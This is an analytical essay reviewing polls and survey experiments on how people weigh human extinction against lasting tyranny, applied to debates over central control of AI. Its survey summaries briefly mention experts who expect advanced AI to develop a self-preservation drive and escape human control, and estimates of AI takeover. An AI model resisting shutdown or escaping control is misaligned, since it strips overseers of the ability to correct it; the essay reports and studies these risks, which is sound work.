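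West German surveys show how much people's answers depended on whether a question mentioned nuclear weapons. The Bundestag's *Ablehnung atomarer Kriegführung durch die Bevölkerung der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (1984) records an exchange between the Green Party and the government over surveys by the armed forces' social science institute in 1978 and 1981. A considerable share of respondents favoured military defence, but according to the Greens, about three quarters of those who answered rejected it if it meant using nuclear weapons on West German territory. The government replied that the samples were not representative and that it was wrong to separate the use of nuclear weapons from defence as a whole.

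The government also cited a poll from August 1984 in which 90% of West Germans wanted to stay in NATO, an alliance that relied on the threat of nuclear war. People can support a threat they would not want anyone to carry out, without contradicting themselves, if they think it will prevent war. They may also have a reason to exaggerate their willingness to fight, because a poll in which many people preferred surrender might encourage an enemy. Hook feared that a promise to disarm would do the same.

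This makes it harder to apply the Cold War results to AI. A public preference for death over subjection might deter a person planning a coup, but it would not deter a misaligned AI system. The outcomes also differ. "Dead" in the British question most naturally meant the respondent's own death, perhaps with millions of others, and many people expected somebody to survive. "Red" meant a kind of government that already existed and might one day fall, as it did. A person's choice between war and Soviet rule therefore does not show whether they would risk human extinction to avoid a tyranny that could never end.

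### Buterin's polls on monopoly and delay

In November 2023, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin polled people on a question much closer to current arguments about AI. If a technology is too dangerous for everyone to be free to use, would they prefer to let one party have a monopoly on it or to delay it by ten years? He ran the polls on three platforms and tried three different monopolists. He reports in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that the vote was overwhelmingly for delay every time, which surprised him.

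His essay doesn't give the vote shares, so "overwhelming" might mean 65% or 95%. But the same option won when the monopolist changed, which suggests people weren't objecting only to companies or only to governments.

The people who came across Buterin's polls and chose to answer them probably distrust centralised power more than most people do. Polling on three platforms helps less than it seems to, because the same sort of person may follow him on all of them. The word "monopolised" would also put many people off. A question about placing the technology "under the supervision of an accountable public agency" might get a different answer, even if the agency had the same powers.

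A vote for delay could also reflect very different values. Suppose a voter thinks that a monopolist has a 5% chance of using the technology to become a permanent ruler, and that a ten-year delay would make the technology safe but forgo ten years of its benefits. She should vote for delay if she thinks permanent rule would be worse than losing 200 years of those benefits. If she put the chance at 50%, she should vote for delay if she thinks permanent rule would be worse than losing only 20 years of them. Someone who sees few benefits in new technology would lose little by waiting, and might choose delay even without fearing a monopolist.

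Buterin took the result partly as a warning about that last attitude. He thought people might be underrating how much good technology does, and said even a decade's delay would be incredibly harmful. But in the same essay he describes extinction as "(almost) the worst possible way" that AI could make the world worse, and he fears that AI surveillance could keep a totalitarian regime in power forever.

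Buterin's question did not mention AI or require anyone to choose between extinction and tyranny. Delay may reduce both dangers, so people who disagreed sharply about which was worse could all have voted for it. The polls are better evidence that his followers would accept a ten-year delay in a technology to avoid a monopoly.

Voters might have chosen differently if the poll had specified who would enforce the ten-year delay and with what powers. The poll also didn't specify what would happen after the ten years. Some voters may have expected the technology to be safe enough for everyone by then, while others may have hoped for another delay.

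### Tegmark's twelve futures

In *Superintelligence survey* (2017), a companion to his book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark asked readers whether they wanted superintelligence to exist, who should be in control if it arrived, and which of twelve possible futures they preferred. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, published charts of the first 14,866 people's answers on its website and promised regular updates, so the percentages depended on when someone viewed them.

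The twelve futures include several that bear on the choice between extinction and domination:

- Under the benevolent dictator, an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, but most people are content with the arrangement.
- In the future named after Orwell's *1984*, a human surveillance state permanently bans the research that would lead to superintelligence.
- In the conquerors scenario, AI takes control and gets rid of humanity.
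- In the self-destruction scenario, people wipe themselves out by other means before anyone builds superintelligence.

Questions about outcomes have an advantage over the Cold War polls and Buterin's. A person who compares the surveillance state with the conquerors doesn't need to estimate how likely either is or what a policy would do, so the answer depends mostly on values. This comparison is also close to the one MIRI's critics have in mind, since the surveillance state prevents superintelligence by controlling everybody.

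But a chart of preferred futures shows little about how people rank the terrible ones. The argument about central control is over whether a surveillance state would be worse than extinction, and if nearly everyone chooses some kind of utopia, very few responses help answer that. A question that offered only those two futures would have been better.

The futures also differ in too many ways. Someone who prefers the benevolent dictator to the surveillance state may do so because people are happy under the dictator, not because an AI rules instead of human officials. Choosing the dictator over self-destruction would show a willingness to accept a kind AI ruler, but it wouldn't show a willingness to accept a cruel human one. The label "benevolent" also makes the dictator more appealing, because it guarantees the ruler's goodwill, which Pettit's republicans would say no subject can rely on.

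Tegmark's survey drew 14,866 responses. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of less than one percentage point, but these respondents had found a survey connected with a book about superintelligence and chosen to fill it in. They were probably far more interested in the subject than the public was, and collecting more responses in the same way would not have corrected that. They also answered years before most people had used a chatbot, so their views may be a poor guide to public opinion now.

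### More recent questions about AI

Recent polls have much better samples, but most do not test how people weigh catastrophe against domination. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that US adults preferred oversight of AI like that of medicines to letting the industry regulate itself. This result is relevant to who should have authority over AI, but respondents could choose the regulator without accepting a greater risk of tyranny. The comparison with medicines also implies much less concentration of power than a single AI project would, since many companies develop and sell medicines and can challenge the regulator in court.

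## Experiments on the value of survival and on who should govern AI

In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of a question, whereas pollsters usually ask everyone the same one. A large difference between the groups' answers therefore probably comes from the detail that changed. Psychologists have used this method to study how bad people think extinction is, and political scientists have used it to study who people want to make the rules for AI. These experiments don't ask people to choose between extinction and lasting tyranny, but a survey could, and researchers could use the answers to estimate how much risk of one people would accept to reduce the risk of the other.

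### How much worse extinction seems than near-extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's expectation about how most people would judge his comparison by asking 1,251 British adults to consider a version of it. The three outcomes were no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. They chose 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. People who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no deaths and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying.

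Parfit was right about what most people think. In the control group, only 23% thought the step to extinction was greater. Schubert and colleagues describe this minority as finding extinction "uniquely bad", but their view may be weaker than that phrase suggests. If no catastrophe scores 0 for badness and the death of 80% of people scores 10, the step to extinction is greater if extinction scores more than 20. Someone in the 23% could therefore think extinction only slightly more than twice as bad as losing 80% of people, which is far from Parfit's own view.

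Other groups read altered versions. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people. In another, it killed nobody but left people unable to have children. A third group read the original outcomes with a reminder to consider the long term, because survivors might recover and go on to a long future. In the utopia version, people read that if humanity survived, it would live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression.

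| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

*Share who thought the step to extinction was greater, among those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst.*

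The American sample had 855 people and the Oxford sample 196. The last column comes from only 71 people who called reducing existential risk their most important cause. Schubert and colleagues recruited them through a newsletter and online groups for people with such interests, so their agreement with Parfit is unsurprising.

The zebra and sterility versions suggest that people usually focus on the victims. When the victims are animals, or nobody dies, more people notice that a species is ending. (The difference between the American sterility and control results could be due to chance.) The reminder had a similar effect, but people who read it also learned that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members, which the control group was not told. Some people in the control group may have assumed that the survivors were doomed anyway, in which case killing them too would add little harm.

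The percentages also leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes some other way, which was 17% of the British control group and about a third of the Oxford one. Some may have misread the question, but others may think that having no world at all is better than having a devastated one.

### What changes if the survivors live under tyranny

None of these versions described a future worse than the present, so we can only infer what people would think about surviving into a tyranny. One clue comes from a separate survey of 183 Americans, in which Schubert and colleagues found that people who expected a better future also tended to think extinction was worse (a correlation of 0.51). Parfit's argument needs the premise that an extra happy person makes the world better, but the same people were, on average, nearly neutral about it.

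If people care about the quality of the future, someone who expects the survivors to live under a tyrant should see less to lose from extinction. The reminder about the long term might also affect views of tyranny. Suppose a woman thinks only about people alive now, and scores extinction at 100 and lasting tyranny at 20 because most people would survive tyranny. She therefore rates tyranny 0.2 times as bad as extinction, and should favour central control on the earlier model's starting figures.

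Then someone reminds her of the long future, which she values at 900, and she believes a tyrant would destroy nine tenths of it. Extinction now scores 1,000 and tyranny 830. She thinks extinction is ten times as bad as she did before, but she should now oppose central control, because tyranny is 0.83 times as bad as extinction, which is above the threshold of 0.6. If she thought a tyrant would destroy only two fifths of the future, tyranny would score 380 and she should still favour central control.

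People care more about extinction when they consider the long term, but this doesn't show that they would accept more tyranny to prevent it. An experiment could test whether they would by adding a version in which humanity survives for a very long time under a ruler nobody can remove.

### Extinction as one priority among several

Later work has found similar views of extinction but also large inconsistencies in how people reason about its probability. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of Americans and Chinese people, conducted from July 2022 to March 2024. In the three surveys that included the question, 66–70% of respondents said extinction within a century would be bad, and 7–9% said it would be good.

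In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be this century to deserve top priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China, while the median estimates of the actual risk were 5% and 15%. These thresholds are very high for anyone who thinks extinction is far worse than problems like bad schools. However, they don't show how people weigh extinction against other problems, because respondents were not told how much the extra effort would reduce the risk. A person could reasonably put healthcare first if she knew how to improve it and doubted that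 governments could do much about extinction.

Two experiments were designed to change people's minds. In the first, with 1,000 Americans, half began by considering a risk to a city of a million people, to make the larger stakes of extinction obvious. Their median threshold for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% for the other half, but they gave extinction no more priority over other issues than the other half did. In the second, people spent 10–15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by its consequences, and most could do the exercises afterwards. The lesson didn't change their thresholds or priorities, but their median estimate of extinction risk was 5%, compared with 12% among people who hadn't taken it.

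People can evidently give a probability without using it to decide what matters. That is a reason to measure how people trade one risk against another by having them choose between stated risks, and to be wary of asking them directly for a number.

### Who should make the rules for AI

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment run in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature affects their choices. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied in whether their purpose was people's safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop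 the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

| Preference | Effect on the chance that people chose a proposal | Differences between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Safety over innovation | About 12 percentage points | Same direction everywhere, but weak in India and possibly chance in China |
| Governments over technology firms | About 3 points | Clear in China, Germany, the UK and the US; Brazilians leaned slightly towards firms |
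| International over national rules | About 3 points | Clear in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK; Chinese respondents preferred national rules |

The purpose of the rules mattered much more than who made them. A safety proposal from national technology firms would beat an innovation proposal from governments acting internationally, because safety's 12-point advantage is larger than the other two effects combined. Both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of pairs, and safety won only roughly 60% of the rest. By the same calculation, governments beat firms only about 53% to 47%.

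The preference for governments also depended on the order of topics. It was 3 to 4 points stronger on the second or third topic than on the first, a difference as large as the average effect. On the first topic, people may have barely preferred governments at all. People also chose whichever proposal was listed first 56% of the time. Random ordering stops this habit from biasing the estimates, but the habit suggests that many respondents had no strong opinion. About 39% failed a demanding attention check, though Lundgren and Tallberg got similar results after excluding them.

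People preferred governments to firms for setting rules about AI in policing and war, but had no clear preference for rules about AI at work. Among respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, the preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker than among people with none of these advantages, and the preference for governments over firms was stronger by about as much. Left-right ideology made little difference.

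These results are only weak evidence of how people view central control of AI. A government that "develops" a regulation might leave companies free to compete under it, or might take them all over. The experiment did not vary how binding the rules would be, how they would be enforced, or whether citizens could remove the regulator, so a respondent could choose safety, governments and international rules every time while picturing something like ordinary product safety standards. It also gave respondents no probability of extinction or of abuse of power.

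The international results are more of a problem for MIRI's treaty, which would put the United States and China in charge, because those were the two countries where people did not prefer international rules. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents wanted national rules for military AI in particular.

### How much risk of catastrophe people will accept

The Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence, which Noetel (2026) describes in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, asked 933 Australians how much risk they would accept. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and extending lives by 20 years. To cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, 80% supported delaying advanced AI by ten years, and a majority supported delays of up to 50 years.

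The ten-year question comes close to giving an exchange rate between delay and risk, because it puts numbers on both. Ten years for 4.5 percentage points is about 2.2 years of delay per point, and four fifths of Australians would accept at least that much. But they didn't have to accept a greater risk of tyranny in exchange, and the question doesn't specify who would enforce the delay. "Catastrophe" is also broader than extinction. The survey fits well with Buterin's polls, in which his followers preferred a ten-year delay to a monopoly, and its sample is much less unusual.

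The refusals are harder to interpret. In the same survey, 94% wanted AI to be at least as safe as commercial flying, where Noetel puts the risk of death at one in 30 million per flight. A 1% risk is 300,000 times as high, yet only half refused it, so at least 44% must have asked for airline-level safety without refusing the 1% risk. These answers don't strictly contradict each other, because one risk is for a single flight and the other is for the whole future of a technology. Still, many people probably meant that AI should be very safe, and didn't have a particular probability in mind.

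Economists can use what governments already spend to save lives to estimate the value of reducing AI risk, without asking people about AI. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* starts from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person. The calculation covers only deaths, so comparing extinction with concentration of power would also require a separate value for avoiding life under a permanent ruler.

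### Methods from the pandemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers measured how much freedom people would give up for safety. Researchers can use the same methods to study AI, but the pandemic figures don't carry over, because lockdowns were temporary and the virus was never going to kill everyone.

The simplest method was to ask people which of two values should come first. *Would You Sacrifice Your Privacy to Protect Public Health?* used a six-point scale that ran from "definitely individual freedoms" to "definitely public health". An answer of 5 shows which way someone leans, but not how many deaths they think would justify a month of lockdown. Most of the polls about AI and power have the same defect.

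Choice experiments measure trade-offs better. *Trade-offs during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports one in which researchers in Portugal asked people to choose between situations that differed in daily deaths, lost income, poverty, schooling and restrictions on daily life. From 2,191 responses, they estimated how strongly each feature deterred people, then divided one estimate by another to calculate how much of one harm people would accept to avoid another. People would accept a strict lockdown instead of mild restrictions to avoid about 24 deaths a day, and would accept losing 30% of their income instead of 10% to avoid about 47 deaths a day.

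Chorus, Sandorf and Mouter (2020), in *Diabolical dilemmas of COVID-19*, asked Dutch adults to choose between ways of ending a lockdown. They described each option only by its effects, without saying whether it would reopen the schools, for example. Like Tegmark's question about futures, this keeps beliefs about policy out of the answer. The method would be especially useful for AI, where a survey could leave out "a single national project" and describe only the resulting chances of extinction and tyranny.

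There is some evidence that such hypothetical choices reflect how people act. *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) gathered about 550,000 responses in 15 countries. An earlier version, by Alsan and colleagues, found that people's stated willingness to give up rights was correlated with behavior such as demand for contact-tracing apps, donations and signing petitions. People who had lived under communist regimes were less willing to give up rights. Living under unchecked power may change how bad people think it is, in which case a survey of people who have never lived under it would be incomplete.

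The information people are given also affects how they make these trade-offs. *The Health of Democracies During the Pandemic*, by Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, reports an experiment with 8,206 people in five Western democracies. Some were told how China and South Korea had infringed civil liberties to contain COVID-19, and they became less willing to sacrifice rights and more worried about losing them in the long run. People would probably trade off extinction and tyranny differently in a survey that described extinction vividly and tyranny in a single word than in one that did the reverse.

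### Finding the point of indifference

One way to measure how people trade extinction risk from AI against concentration of power is to offer them a choice between two futures. In the first, humanity certainly survives, but under a lasting tyranny. The second is a gamble in which everyone dies with probability p, and otherwise humanity has a free future. The researcher changes p until the respondent finds the two options equally good. Health economists use the same technique, called the standard gamble, to measure how bad people think an illness is.

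Suppose a man takes the gamble when p, the chance of extinction, is 10% and refuses it at 50%. The researcher tries 30%, which he refuses, and then 15%, which he accepts. At 20% he can't decide. If he is weighing the outcomes by their probabilities, certain tyranny is as bad to him as a 20% chance of extinction, so he judges tyranny to be one fifth as bad as extinction.

In the notation of the earlier model, his expected loss is Lt if he accepts the tyranny and p·Lx if he gambles. At the point of indifference these are equal:

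Lt = p·Lx, so Lt/Lx = p

The ratio in the model is therefore p, and the exchange rate is 1/p. A person who is indifferent at 20% would accept up to five percentage points of added tyranny risk to remove one point of extinction risk. In the starting case, where the threshold is 0.6, that person should support central control, and someone indifferent at 80% should oppose it.

Researchers have to state the probabilities in these experiments, because people's own estimates are unstable. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event of about an hour where Soares, MIRI's president, argued that AI threatens extinction. Respondents' average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose by six percentage points. If a survey let people use their own probabilities, a persuasive talk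 might appear to have changed their values when it had changed only their estimates.

A conjoint version would have people choose between two futures that each carry some chance of extinction and some chance of lasting tyranny. If raising the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points made people 25 points less likely to choose a future, and raising the risk of tyranny by the same amount made them 10 points less likely, people would be judging tyranny to be about 0.4 times as bad as extinction. Researchers could also vary how cruel the ruler is, or whether the ruler is a person or an AI, and see how the ratio changes.

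### People who think tyranny is worse

The indifference question doesn't work for anyone who thinks lasting tyranny is worse than extinction. Such a person prefers the gamble to the tyranny at every value of p, even at 100%, where the gamble is certain extinction. Since she is never indifferent, the question can't distinguish someone who thinks tyranny is slightly worse than extinction from someone who thinks it is ten times worse.

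She needs a different choice, between certain extinction and a gamble that leads to lasting tyranny with probability q and otherwise to a free future for humanity. She is indifferent when Lx = q·Lt, which makes tyranny 1/q times as bad as extinction. If she is indifferent at q = 50%, she judges tyranny twice as bad as extinction. At 25%, she judges it four times as bad, as in the earlier example of a tyranny with a value of −3.

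A survey should therefore first ask respondents whether certain extinction or certain lasting tyranny is worse, then use their answer to decide which gamble to offer them. The answers to the first question would also be interesting in themselves, since none of the Cold War polls included quite this question.

### Small probabilities and refusals

Respondents who think extinction is vastly worse than tyranny pose a different problem. An indifference point of 1% implies an exchange rate of 100 to one, and a point of 0.1% implies 1,000 to one, but few people have a firm feeling for the difference between a 1% and a 0.1% chance of everyone dying. A survey would therefore be least accurate on the answers that matter most to Parfit's followers. The error often wouldn't affect the policy, though. Both points are far below the starting case's threshold, so people with either one should support central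 control.

People also tend to give extra weight to certainty. A respondent may choose the tyranny because "certainly survives" is reassuring, which would make her seem to mind tyranny less than she does. A researcher can check for this by halving both risks, offering a choice between a 50% chance of tyranny and a p/2 chance of extinction, with a free future otherwise in both cases. Someone who was indifferent at a 20% risk of extinction should now be indifferent at 10%. If she accepts a 20% risk instead, certainty probably influenced her first answer.

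Others won't trade at all. Alsan and colleagues note that many people regard civil liberties as "sacred" and "nontradable", and in Britain in 1961, 48% refused to choose between being Red and being dead. People may refuse on the principle that nobody should submit to a tyrant or gamble with everyone's lives, or because history makes them doubt that any tyranny would last forever. Researchers need to let people refuse and then ask them why, to distinguish values from beliefs about the world.

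Excluding people who refuse to answer can make a divided public look like a large majority. Suppose 100 people take the survey and 30 refuse to answer. Of the other 70, 50 (71%) are indifferent at some point below 60% and so should favour central control in the starting case. Support across the whole sample would be only 50% if the 30 refused because they would never submit to a tyrant, but it might be 80% if they refused because they would never gamble with extinction.

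## What surveys of experts show

Surveys of experts show which dangers specialists worry about and which they think deserve more work, but they don't measure how much risk of tyranny people would accept to reduce the risk of extinction. The answers depend heavily on who took part. At a meeting of people who work on existential risk, most wanted more effort to go into preventing a human takeover. When a much larger group of AI researchers named their single greatest worry, few mentioned extinction or tyranny.

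### The Summit on Existential Security

The Summit on Existential Security is an invitation-only meeting for people who lead work on existential risk. In February 2026 its organisers asked attendees how likely "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" was before 2100, and 59 of them agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people put the risk at 70% or higher.

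Attendees also estimated the year by which AGI would have a 50% chance of existing. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median estimate was 2033. Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

The organisers then asked whether, "on the current margin", people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into each of several problems. They scored the answers from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. Making the future better if humanity survives averaged +0.51, and misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14.

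That last figure is close to zero, and would have been zero if about eight people had each answered one step higher on the scale. Responses also differed by when people expected AGI. Those who expected it by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less. People who expect AGI soon may think that researchers have too little time to solve alignment. If so, the two groups disagree about how likely an AI takeover is, but may agree about how bad it would be.

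Attendees could also pick up to three kinds of work that most needed much more money and effort. Advocacy, policy and governance, and advocacy aimed at companies ranked highest. Technical AI safety ranked tenth of 14, with 15%. Someone who feared an AI takeover most could still have answered this way if they thought laws would now do more than further laboratory research to prevent one.

### Objections to the summit survey

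One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a particular set of views, given them memos urging more work on human takeover, and then presented the results as what leaders in AI safety think. The critic guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk. Another commenter said the event should have included leading critics of the consensus from five groups, among them MIRI, campaigners for a pause and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee thought two or three of the five were decently represented.

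The organisers accepted that the attendees were a selected group but doubted that the memos had influenced them much. Soon after the memos went online, the organisers began ranking them by attendees' votes. Memos about the dangers of AI that obeys its operators ranked very high, while some that the organisers had promoted at the start did not. Many attendees had probably thought about the question before, and the organisers believed, without full data, that many had answered it before reading the memos.

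This is a reasonable reply to the complaint about the memos, but not to the one about selection. The votes show that concern about human takeover was popular among the people invited, but the critic's point was that other people would have voted differently. Selection probably affected the risk estimates too, since someone who thinks AGI is a century away is unlikely to make a career in AI safety.

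The critic also found the question about resources confusing. Some attendees may have imagined extra money and asked for more of everything. Others may have imagined a fixed budget, where more work on human takeover meant cutting something else. For them, a negative score for misaligned AI would mean only that it was the easiest area to cut.

### A neglected danger need not be a worse one

Even if every attendee understood the question the same way, +0.78 would not show that they thought a human takeover was worse than an AI takeover. People can want more work on the smaller of two problems because hardly anyone is working on it.

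Suppose that 1,000 people work on misaligned AI and 50 on human takeover, and that misaligned AI is five times as important. Suppose also that the good an extra person does is proportional to the importance of the problem and inversely proportional to the number of people already working on it. One more person would then do four times as much good by working on human takeover, since 1/50 is four times 5/1,000. If the two fields were the same size, the extra person should work on misaligned AI. (These numbers are invented.)

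Some attendees reasoned this way. One wrote that all the problems were extremely important, so the answers reflected which ones seemed most neglected. Another favoured work on human takeover partly because politicians and the public might find the threat easier to understand. The organisers reported broad agreement in attendees' memos that the dangers of obedient AI "could be equally important to alignment". This is closer to a comparison of the two dangers, but it is the organisers' summary, not a survey result. It is also weaker than Forethought's suggestion that a human takeover could be worse.

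An earlier debate on the EA Forum had the same problem. The forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Tremlett (2025), in *Discussion Thread*, asked members to vote on whether it is better, on the margin, to reduce the chance of "our extinction" than to increase the value of futures in which "we" survive. Lasting tyranny is one such future, so the vote looks like a choice between the two dangers.

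But "we" meant all intelligent life that originates on Earth, including AI. If an AI killed every human and built its own civilisation, that would not count as extinction. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who mostly kept to this definition, classed nearly all work against AI takeover as improving the future rather than preventing extinction, and voted accordingly. William Kiely thought the definition completely changed the statement's meaning, so he ignored it and agreed fairly strongly that preventing extinction should come first. Two people with the same views about AI could therefore have voted on opposite sides, so the vote count would not show which danger the forum's members thought worse.

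The reasons members gave are more useful. Several put extinction first because they doubted that anyone could predictably improve the distant future, even though one of them thought improving it was probably more important. Others weren't convinced that survival would be good, because the future might contain more suffering than happiness. One participant's view depended on how likely each danger was rather than how bad it would be. This participant had come to think that alignment was easy and governance hard, so the main danger was a government or company using obedient AI to lock in a dystopia.

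Another member, jackva, thought the exercise was unhelpful because few measures predictably serve one aim and not the other, and because publicly debating trade-offs between extinction and other harms would alienate people. The first objection applies less to central control, which, if its critics are right, is one of the few measures that would reduce the risk of extinction by increasing the risk of concentrated power.

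### A wider panel of experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed a broader group in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, using a Delphi study, in which panel members answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, including technical researchers, policy advisers and governance specialists. They answered three rounds of questions between September and November 2025.

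The experts each chose, from a list of 24 risks, the three that most concerned them over the next five years. Of these experts, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks and 23.5% chose power centralisation, compared with the 12.5% expected for each risk if they had chosen at random. Power centralisation ranked second, but three other risks were within two percentage points of it.

The study also defined power centralisation very broadly, as AI-driven concentration of power and resources that leads to an unfair distribution of benefits and more inequality. An expert who expected a few companies to become extremely rich could choose this risk without expecting anyone to become a dictator. Experts who feared losing control to AI may have divided their support among several items, including misaligned AI, dangerous capabilities and loss of human agency.

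For the risks they knew about, experts also estimated how severe the harm would be by 2030:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe if current practices continue | With pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | about 17% | 7% |

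The differences in the middle column are small compared with the uncertainty. For power centralisation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 25%.

An outcome counted as a "catastrophe" if it involved more than a million deaths, a threat to humanity's existence, a financial loss of over $100 billion, a global collapse of democracy, or "authoritarian lock-in". Experts therefore had to put lasting tyranny and extinction at the same level, whether they thought tyranny was as bad as extinction or only a hundredth as bad. This means the similar scores for power centralisation and misaligned AI are not evidence that experts consider tyranny and extinction equally bad. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across types of harm, and suggest that lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

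The table's last row matters for central control because merging projects is supposed to reduce the danger from races. The panel rated competition and power centralisation almost equally severe (3.49 and 3.47 on a scale from 1 to 5), so its answers don't clearly support a policy that would reduce one and increase the other. For nearly all 24 risks, the experts assigned the most responsibility for dealing with them to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Some of these organisations would also be in charge under central control.

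The panel probably worried more than AI experts in general do. Some members had nominated themselves, and 79% were from Europe or North America. Members also rated severity only for risks in their own field, and people who study a risk may be especially concerned about it.

### What researchers mention without a list

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", rather than offering a list of risks, which can remind people of dangers they would not have thought of. In June and July 2024 they emailed people who had recently published papers on AI. They got 4,260 usable responses, 3,718 of which answered this question.

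Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse, misinformation and job losses. Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk, while 4.0% concerned alignment and control, 3.9% concentration of power and 1.0% disempowerment. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a normal technology, and that public debate pays too much attention to speculative dangers.

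The low figures for both dangers show that neither is the main worry of most researchers, but not that researchers think either is unlikely. A researcher who could name only one worry might choose misinformation because it was already happening, even if she thought there was a 10% chance of extinction later. Members of the Delphi panel could each choose three risks, which would let her include both.

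Sorting the answers into categories also involved some judgement. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes reading and sorting them by hand after automated methods proved unhelpful. Many researchers wrote about misuse, but few explained who would misuse AI or how. The study's example of malicious use mentions armed forces and "profit-hungry corporations", so that category probably includes some people who feared the powerful. Its example of concentration of power is about a few companies controlling computing power and data, which is very different from a ruler whom nobody can remove.

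Researchers disagreed partly about what AI will become. 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable. Around 5% of those who agreed named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. The answers are more than two years old, and some researchers may have changed their minds about AGI since.

Many of the same researchers seemed uneasy about concentrated control, though few called it their greatest worry. Most agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting research priorities, and most wanted advanced models to be open source. The survey didn't define "open source", so some of them may not have been endorsing open weights.

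Only about 8% of the people invited to take part did so, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, two thirds of them academics, on how far they agreed with nine statements. The answers formed two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool that would have no goals of its own and that people could always switch off. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself and escape control.

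Safety researchers were much closer to the second view. They averaged 1.3 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) for the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 2.9 for academics and 2.7 for people in industry. However, only about 9% of the experts were safety researchers, and most of those came from a single fellowship programme.

The two views partly overlapped. Of all the experts, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least 20% must have agreed with both statements.

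An expert who thinks AI will remain an obedient tool has little reason to fear an AI takeover, but good reason to worry about who owns the tool. Field's survey included no statements about concentration of power, so it can't show whether people in the tool camp have this worry. They tended to want AGI sooner and to think catastrophic risks were overstated, so many may not have worried much about either danger.

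Field also found that the least concerned experts knew the least about AI safety. Across the whole sample, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Field suggests that explaining such ideas better would improve the debate. That may be true, but the correlation does not show that learning about them makes people worried, because people who already find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it.

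### National security practitioners

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who might have to run or oversee a system of central control. The 111 respondents answered between 30 April and 15 July 2026, and 87% had worked for the US government. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 15% to 75%.

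Far fewer respondents saw a serious risk of mass death. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), only 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million or more people by 2050. The question about losing control specified that people would have no way to regain it. Unless many respondents skipped one of the questions, some must have thought that permanently losing control was quite likely but that a death toll of 10 million was not.

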